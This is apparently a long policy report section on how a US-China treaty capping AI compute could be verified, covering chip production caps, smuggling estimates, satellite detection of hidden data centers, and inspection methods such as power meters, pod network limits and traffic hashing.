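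Wenger expects the economic cost to be modest or even negative. He argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a pause would let revenue catch up with spending, and that a stock market correction now would be milder than one later. Recent growth in demand is evidence against this. Tom's Hardware reported that token use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold for agents and nearly threefold for humans between February and August 2026. OpenRouter is only one platform, and most of those tokens were cheap rereading. Still, if the supply of data centers were fixed, demand growing at that rate would soon exceed it and prices would rise.

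### Chip production

A cap on chip production would limit computing power before chips reach data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten list such a cap in two of the eight proposals they compare: MIRI's draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count their output more easily than they could watch thousands of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's AI chips through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about 20 times Aguirre's ceiling (own arithmetic).

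A production cap works slowly because it doesn't affect chips already sold. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for a fifth of all capacity ever sold. If the two governments froze production at today's level, the world's stock of computing power would still double in about 15 months, instead of nine without the freeze. After three years it would be 3.5 times as large as now, instead of 16 times (own arithmetic, ignoring chips that wear out).

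Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a cap on chip production would mainly restrict other users. Leading laboratories might even end up with a larger share of computing power, since they can pay more for scarce chips. A production cap is therefore a sensible way to limit total computing power, but a poor way to slow a particular laboratory.

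### A laboratory's own research

A limit on the share of computing capacity that a laboratory spends on its own research would target particular laboratories. It would not restrict services for customers, and it would cover experiments, which a limit on running agents would miss. AI 2027 projects that experiments will use at least three times as much computing power as the AI agents that design them.

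Limiting research to a percentage of a company's computing power can still allow a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI uses half of them for research, which Kokotajlo says is typical of leading laboratories, a limit of 10% of the company's total would cut the number used for research from 850,000 to 170,000, which is still 1.7 times Aguirre's ceiling. Even if OpenAI used only a tenth of those to run agents and the rest for experiments, it could run 170,000 agents (own arithmetic, with the same assumptions as before). An absolute limit, or a percentage that falls as the company grows, would limit research more effectively.

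The parties would also have to agree on which chips to include in the total when calculating the percentage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is unclear whether OpenAI's published power figures include the chips with which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips could be equivalent to up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. If they counted, OpenAI's research allowance would grow by the same proportion.

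This limit is the hardest to check because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments within a day. Keeping the two activities in separate buildings would help. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A would make the activity of frontier training centers public and keep the activity of centers that serve customers private. Inspectors could then compare the sizes of the two groups, but they would still need some assurance that nobody was doing research in the private centers.

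### Why a fixed limit loosens

Capacity limits, like training caps, become less restrictive over time, partly because hardware improves. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the peak speed of its chips on 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold. If the chips under a fixed FLOP/s ceiling had improved like the world's stock, the ceiling would have allowed about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of that year as at the beginning (own calculation).

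The gap comes from how agents work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the study, reports that Epoch AI modeled requests in which an agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones. Such work depends on the size and speed of memory and on the links between chips. Nvidia's latest products have improved these more than raw computing speed. By this measure, one GB300 chip does the work of eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips.

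The growth may slow, because the move from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips should bring a gain of only about 2.2-fold. The eightfold figure also describes potential performance. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s reached only about half the performance that Epoch AI's model predicted.

A limit in gigawatts could loosen faster than one in FLOP/s, because newer chips can run more agents on the same power. NVIDIA advertises up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on GB300 systems as on H200s. That is a seller's best case, but a company could multiply the number of agents it runs by replacing old chips, without building anything, so a cap on new data centers would have to cover new chips in existing ones too. Software can also get more work out of the same chips without changing their peak speed. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of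 assigning the parts of a task that need the most memory to some chips and the parts that need the most arithmetic to others.

Each of these limits weakens as models improve, because the same performance takes less computation. The price of achieving a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, which describes a September 2026 report by Epoch AI. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, so the computation needed has fallen more slowly. If it fell only fivefold a year, a ceiling that allows a million agents today would allow five million equally capable ones next year and 25 million the year after (own arithmetic).

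The parties could account for more efficient chips and models by measuring how many agents a given amount of power can run. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, has built a benchmark that replays real coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. A technical body could run a similar test every year on the newest chips and models, and lower the limits in FLOP/s and gigawatts as the number of agents per megawatt rises. Inspectors would still count only chips and power. The benchmark would need to change often, because chipmakers already tune their products to the published one, and a treaty would give governments a reason to want low scores, which would keep the limits higher.

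## Finding and counting the chips

Training caps, capability tiers and limits on running models can restrict only the chips that both governments know about. Koopmanschap and Barten focused their July 2026 study on this problem. They sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals by what each would help do: keep known chips from doing prohibited work, bring every new chip into a monitored facility, or find undeclared chips. They then asked whether the measures would still work as the number of chips needed for a violation fell.

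They conclude that undeclared chips would be the first thing to defeat a regime. Inspectors can monitor known chips in a cluster of any size and, as a last resort, cut their power. They can also track new chips from the handful of factories that make them. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find, and the eight proposals give less attention to this problem than to checks inside known sites.

### Declaring what exists

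Each government would first declare the number, type, owner and location of its AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to confirm these declarations. Foreign inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. This requires no new technology, but each country has to let the other's inspectors in.

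Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because very few factories make the chips. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

The parties also have to decide how small a site they can ignore. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could spread a large training run across sites with only about 5,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Many of these data centers probably hold few AI chips, but someone would have to check them. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 H100s to 100 would add more than 8,000 sites to check (own arithmetic).

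### Checking declarations against records

Inspectors can test a declaration by comparing it with what manufacturers produced and sellers delivered. If a company bought more chips than inspectors can find, it has to account for the rest.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how comparing a company's chip imports with the chips at its sites can help inspectors. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling into China, cites a press report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. When Nvidia cataloged the servers at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 had the computing power of about 111,000 Nvidia H100s, because most were newer models. Nobody has proved where they went, and a gap like this can have innocent causes, such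 as chips in storage. But inspectors can use it to decide which company to question and about how many chips.

Comparing two countries' trade statistics can reveal possible chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

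Public records show only a small part of the illicit chip trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records covering about six months and found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators learn of about a quarter of all smuggling.

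These figures come from a trade that Beijing has not agreed to stop, and reselling the chips is legal in China. Under a shared cap, Beijing would have to police its own market, so far fewer chips might leak. Owners of the chips already in China will hesitate to declare them if that exposes their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. A treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. Without one, several hundred thousand H100-equivalents could be outside the regime from the start.

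Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much computing power could be missing worldwide. Of the equivalent of 20.2 million H100 chips, Epoch AI had assigned 15.7 million, or 78%, to a named company. (Koopmanschap and Barten simply write "chips", but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) shows that the figures are H100-equivalents.) About 1.1 million of the rest belonged to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to other owners, which Epoch AI says include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. Most of the capacity held by these other owners is therefore not suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of it, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

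The bound on hidden capacity is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI assigns chips to owners from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports and does not track individual chips. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. This had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the entire bound.

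Treaty inspectors would have serial numbers and company accounts, so their count should be much more accurate. It would need to be, because a 1% error in a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 202,000, enough for 20 hidden sites of 10,000 each (own arithmetic).

### Following new chips from the factory

Counting new chips is easier because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the world's most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

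Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime with three parts:

- Inspectors follow each chip through manufacture, testing and packaging until a monitored data center installs it.
- Governments refuse transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the regime, unless there is a special reason to allow them.
- Any factory whose output inspectors cannot track has to stop production.

They expect this to work today, since governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

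Inspectors can check a count of finished chips against the number of components shipped. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, contains two processor dies (pieces of silicon) and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers shipped 8 million stacks for Blackwell chips, enough for 1 million chips, and the packaging plants reported only 900,000, inspectors would have to find the other 800,000 stacks or the 100,000 chips that contain them (own example). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much memory, processor and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use, so analysts can already begin this kind of check.

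Tracking shipments also has a modest precedent. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, to make sure the servers reached their intended data centers. Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force to tighten the rules.

After installation, the chips could help confirm their location. Scher and Thiergart discuss a method in which a chip responds to signals from servers in known places, and the servers measure how long each response takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometers away (own calculation). Each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and the method fails if someone can copy the key. Today's chips probably need better protection against tampering before two rival governments could rely on this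 method. Until then, inspectors and cameras could confirm where the chips are.

If tracking works, the governments have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can go missing afterward. Old chips would also make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. At the recent rate of growth, all of today's AI chips would provide about a sixteenth of it in three years (own arithmetic). This would reduce the risk of a cheater overtaking everyone else, but it would not help enforce a training cap, because 10,000 hidden chips could still perform as many operations as before.

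It makes sense to start recording chip sales before a treaty exists. A government that expects an agreement has time to set chips aside, and inspectors who arrive years later would have to reconstruct the sales from whatever paperwork survives.

### Huawei's separate supply chain

Records from TSMC and ASML reveal much less about the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of their processors, and CXMT is starting to supply high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents.

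Outside estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that a US government figure for 2025 was 200,000 AI chips for all of China, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei alone. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000. If each chip is worth about half an H100, the lowest and highest figures differ by 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 30 sites with 10,000 each (own arithmetic).

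Foreign memory makers' records would help inspectors count only some of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the Ascend chips made in 2026 contain foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The other 990,000 probably use Chinese memory, so the foreign records would cover about a third of production (own arithmetic). That share would fall after the stockpile runs out, which should happen this year. Inspectors would need access to SMIC and CXMT, which would require Beijing's agreement.

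One dominant manufacturer makes monitoring possible, but someone still has to check who its customers really are. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, despite US export rules. That is enough for about 1.5 million of Huawei's two-die chips (own arithmetic).

For now, far more computing power could go missing from Nvidia's production than from Huawei's. If inspectors lost track of 1% of each company's production this year, they would miss 230,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia and 8,800 from Huawei (own arithmetic). About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to customs data in Epoch AI's overview. China therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to demand access to the other side's records. This balance could shift if a treaty takes long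 to negotiate. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production.

### Searching for the rest

Each government would look for undeclared chips with satellites and its other intelligence tools, known as national technical means. It could then demand a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection, to any suspicious site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with such visits. It adds that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so documents from the suppliers of those parts could also point to a hidden site.

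According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find unconcealed data centers above 10 megawatts mainly because of their cooling equipment. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock.

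The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this limit and note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their study does not cover legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

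The amount of computing power within a limit in megawatts also depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company statements that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. At that ratio, a site with Huawei's chips would reach 10 megawatts with about 4,800 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic), so it would be easier to find than a site with the same computing power from H100s. By contrast, Nvidia advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt for its newer Rubin chips as for Blackwell, so more computing power will fit into a site too small for satellites to recognize.

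Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They admit that researchers have barely studied concealment.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that a state could in principle train a large model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, at great expense, and that satellites probably would not detect the site once it was running. Construction would be much harder to hide, because the site would need 150 to 200 megawatts and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables.

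Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Technicians have to fix many such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Their analysis suggests that intelligence agencies should pay at least as much attention to construction, deliveries and maintenance as to finished sites.

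People may be the best source of information. A large data center needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it, and several of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers. But smaller sites employ fewer people, so this method also works less well for them.

### What a hidden site could do

Satellites might miss a site with up to about 10,000 H100s even if the country made no special effort to conceal it. At 40% utilization, a site that size would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^25 in 29 days, but it would need about 8 years to reach 10^27, the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*. Whether the site seriously threatens the agreement therefore depends heavily on the cap. The next table gives the smallest cluster that could reach each cap within a year (own arithmetic, assuming 40% utilization and one kilowatt per H100).

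| Training cap | H100s needed | Power | Detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 80 kW | Looks like any small commercial building or container |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or supermarket |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 8 MW | Slightly below the size that satellites reliably detect |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW | Satellites should find it |

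A lower cap is thus harder to police and makes cheating more rewarding. In a year, the hidden site could perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 126 times what an honest developer could use under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but only an eighth of what the developer could use under a cap of 10^27 (own arithmetic).

A higher cap would not by itself make hidden chips less dangerous, because a hidden site can train the same model whatever the treaty allows. If governments set the cap at 10^24 FLOP to leave a wide safety margin, they can tolerate some small violations, because a model trained on 80 hidden chips would still be far from dangerous. But if better algorithms make 10^24 FLOP enough to train a dangerous model, every undetected cluster of 80 chips would matter, and no known method could find them all. The search therefore has to be able to find any hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous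 model. That size may be well above the legal limit at first, and it will shrink as algorithms improve.

### Whether chip tracking is mass surveillance

Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centers to register with the government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. When the plan appeared in July 2026, several critics called these rules a "global panopticon" or an "Orwellian dystopia". Scott Alexander replied the same month in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

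Alexander compares this with US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register, admit inspectors and guard against theft, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they have not created a police state. AI chips should be easier to regulate, since fewer and larger companies make them. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the industry more tightly regulated than around 95% of US industries, instead of 50%. In January the Trump administration had already ordered chipmakers to verify their customers' identity and security, as part of its rules for selling some chips to China, and hardly anyone objected.

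Ordinary people would not need a license for a phone or laptop. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might have to limit it or require the devices to use chips that cannot train AI. Alexander concedes a real loss of freedom, because the plan would stop companies from training new models that anyone could download, but enforcing that rule would not involve searching anyone's computer.

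The reply is convincing for the registry, which would mostly affect large companies that already keep detailed records. The comparison with medicines is weaker in other respects. Plan A would eventually let either Washington or Beijing halt the chips in both countries, whereas no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy. A treaty may also fail at a level of leakage that drug regulators can tolerate.

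The objection also gets stronger as the number of chips needed to do serious harm falls. As long as it takes 10,000 chips, inspectors can concentrate on about a thousand large sites. If 80 were enough, they would have to cover universities and small businesses, and rely more on informants. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already include monitoring where AI researchers work. A defense of chip registries does not justify such monitoring, because it is surveillance of people.

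## Checking what declared data centers and laboratories do

Chip-use verification means determining what work a known chip is doing, ideally without exposing the secrets stored on the same machines. Inspectors can count every chip in a data center without learning what the chips are computing, because an H100 does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model above the cap. They could find out by reading the code and copying the data, but the machines also hold the model's parameters, the company's training methods, its customers' conversations and perhaps military work. Full access would therefore give a rival much of what it could hope to gain by cheating.

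In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and four colleagues split the task into four questions:

- Did the operator describe its work truthfully?
- Does that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does the operator have chips that nobody knows about?

A cheater has to defeat the checks on only one question, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest set of checks. All the checks except the search for hidden chips take place at declared sites.

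### Snapshots and random samples

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design that much of the later research builds on. In this design, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments and computes a hash of the copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy changes. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

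Inspectors later pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the operator has to supply the transcript of the run that produced it. Retraining the whole model would take as much computing as the original run, so a secure computer repeats only short stretches of the run to check whether the transcript produces the snapshot. An operator that doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building can send the selected chips to a neutral site.

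Sampling keeps the work manageable. The number of chips to inspect is

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

where p is the desired chance of catching a violation and q is the share of chips that hold evidence of it. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips took part in a prohibited run, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. After 30 days about 95% of the 1,000 hold one, so q is 0.95%, and inspecting about 240 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 100 chips took part, inspectors would need about 2,400 (own arithmetic, with Shavit's snapshot rate).

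Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors worldwide, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. Shavit assumed a world total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is somewhat less computing power than the world probably has now. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a violation could involve a tenth as many chips, so a 90% chance of catching it would require about 2,300 inspectors (own arithmetic).

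Shavit's design depends on security features that many chips lacked at the time. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model or doing other heavy computation, such as climate modeling. Newer methods are designed to collect more information from outside the chip.

### Reading the power supply

In each training step, chips draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single power meter for a whole facility could detect the training cycle. The cycle's frequency drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used an algorithm from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing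 frequency through noise.

When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding training. Only one defeated the method over short periods, and the method still detected at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small experiments, an operator hiding training this way needed 93 to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

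These results are strong for a cheap device that does not interact with the operator's software, but they come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real facility with many chips. The method detects a regular cycle regardless of its cause, so it would falsely flag other work with a similar cycle.

A sensor closer to the chip gives more detail but needs more access. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded five seconds at a time. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Disguising training made it harder to recognize but also slowed it by 28 to 69%. They tested only one chip, and the probe would have to be installed inside the server, probably with inspectors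 on site.

Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that uses these readings and tests it against operators who try to evade it. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the detector averaged 98% accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise but only 43% on the hardest. A bigger problem is that the operator's own software supplies the readings, so a rival government would want a second source.

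Scher and Thiergart suggest making outside sensors more reliable by giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would read the code while the site did its usual, permitted work, and record its power use and network traffic. Afterward they would watch only the sensors and ask to see the code again if the readings changed. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years.

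### Limiting how groups of chips communicate

Inspectors could also limit how much data each group of chips can send out, which would make a large training run impractical at a site permitted only to run models. After each training step, the chips have to combine their corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, these corrections take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Groups that only run a model send out just text. A group of 128 H100s might write 64,000 tokens a second, or about 13 megabytes a second even with 200 bytes of packaging per token. If a link could carry no more than that, one exchange of corrections would take more than four hours instead of about a second (own arithmetic, at 10% utilization for inference).

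Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into "pods" of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors would check the cabling and networking equipment and leave cameras behind. They would not need to see any code, and the method would not require new chips. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the most promising methods for early use and think it is feasible in less than a year.

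How well slow links between pods prevent banned training depends on the training cap. At 40% utilization, a single pod of 128 H100s would take about 620 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 226 days to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 and 54 hours to reach its monitored threshold of 10^22 (this report's calculation). Slow links also hinder some permitted services, such as generating video.

Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that current prototypes would probably be ineffective because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to generate trial answers, which slow links hardly affect. A treaty that relied on pods would need another way to find out whether the answers were being used for training.

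### Recording traffic and re-running work

One way to check what a data center does is to keep a record of its traffic that the operator can't change later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the other government, while the operator stores the original data. If inspectors later pick a hash, the operator has to deliver the matching original to a secure facility for checking.

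Governments that distrust each other's chips could still use the device, because optical splitters let both sides watch the signals and confirm that it is working as agreed. If 0.1% of the records are false, the same sampling formula gives a 96% chance that checking 3,200 at random will expose at least one, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would monitor the traffic leaving a data center, not the computation inside, so it could catch the results of undeclared work as they left but would not stop the work.

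At the secure facility, a computer repeats the declared work and compares the results. Until recently, an operator could blame a mismatch in inference on random noise, because the same model often gives slightly different results for the same question. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports experiments on four types of Nvidia chip in which a checker predicted the output down to the last bit. The checker needs details of the hardware, the software, the model's parameters and how the system grouped the requests. With that information, the operator would have to explain even a small mismatch.

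Both governments have to trust the computers that do the checking. In one arrangement that Baker and his co-authors describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards these computers, while the operator's side controls the room around them and everything that leaves it, with shielding against radio signals if necessary. The only output might be "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart estimated that a system for re-running samples of training would take one to five years to develop, largely because such a facility would be hard to build.

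Inspectors then add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with what the chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. The operator passes if the chips had too little time left over for a violation. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a declared run of 10^25 FLOP actually takes 1.5 × 10^25. The difference is innocent but equals five times MIRI's cap (own arithmetic), so inspectors would have to confirm that the extra operations were repeats.

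### Security inside and beside the chip

Chips could provide the most precise evidence. Some already have secure boot, which lets only approved system software run. Some also support Confidential Computing, which can run an agreed program on two parties' encrypted data without revealing either party's data to the other. A chip with both features could sign a certificate stating which model, code and data it had used. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology.

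A pilot project between friendly parties is much easier to protect than an agreement between rivals. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and neither government would fully trust chips from the other's suppliers. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

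A separate security processor next to each AI chip would avoid some of these problems. Engineers could keep it simple, add it to existing servers and let both countries examine the design. The processor would sit in a tamper-proof case and could compare the AI chip's activity with the declaration or control which other chips the AI chip may contact. Scher and Thiergart expected such devices to take two to five years to develop, though perhaps less than two for a version that fits existing chips. Manufacturers would then have to make and install millions of them.

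The table summarizes the options. The development times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024, except where it describes the state of the research.

| Method | What it can show | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Chips and cabling match the declaration, and so does the code if inspectors may read it | The building, possibly the code | Usable now |
| Site power meter | Training may be under way | The main power cable | Tested on simulated data |
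| Limits between pods | A pod is not part of a large conventional training run | Network equipment, cameras | Less than a year |
| Traffic recorder | Which data entered and left | Every outside data cable | Design |
| Re-running samples | Declared work took place as described | Confidential records, in a trusted facility | One to five years |
| Security features in chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Chips that both sides trust | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure against states |
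| Separate security processors | What a chip is doing, with the option to restrict it | A device beside each chip or server | Two to five years |

### Six layers

Since each method has gaps, Baker and his co-authors combine them into six layers. Three rely on technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and power meters and similar sensors. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer includes some way to answer all four questions, so it could in principle verify an agreement by itself. If someone found a flaw in the chips, for example, inspectors could still use power meters and whistleblower reports.

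Three layers of verification that each miss 30% of violations would together miss only 2.7% if they fail independently (own arithmetic). They might not, because a government that controls the building, the staff and the suppliers can work against several layers at once. If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, the miss rate stays at 30%.

The human layers help with this problem, because tampering with chips or sensors requires people, any of whom might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the work, leaving fewer potential witnesses. Baker and his co-authors expect the human layers to be available first, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. They think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress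 on them.

### A week at one site

A declared inference site with 10,000 H100s shows how the checks would fit together. In this illustration, the site runs one approved model with 100 billion parameters, and both governments have accepted methods that are still in development. The operator has declared its chips and software and has given inspectors a hash of the model. The chips are in 79 pods of up to 128 each. (The figures are own arithmetic, with the same assumptions as before.)

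On Monday the resident inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration. If someone had swapped or removed 1% of the chips, a random sample of 230 would have a 90% chance of including one of them. The inspectors also examine the seals on the network equipment and review the camera footage.

The power meter runs all week. If inspectors judged each five-minute period separately, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms a week, and they would soon stop taking alarms seriously. They therefore judge each day's readings together. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the chance of any false alarm during the week is below 1%.

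Over the week the site generates about 3 trillion tokens, or 3 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. On Wednesday the inspectors choose 3,200 answers at random, and the operator delivers the original records to the secure facility. Eight H100s can re-run them in about 13 minutes. If 0.1% of the answers had come from an undeclared model, the check would very probably find one. If the share were 0.01%, which would still be 300,000 answers, the chance of finding one would be 27%.

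Suppose the meter records a steady pattern of traffic for most of a night. The operator says its engineers were testing new software with simulated requests. The inspectors ask for the job log, compare it with the recorded traffic and have part of the test re-run. If the log and the re-run match the traffic, they close the case. If either doesn't match, or if the operator refuses, they report an unexplained event to the treaty body.

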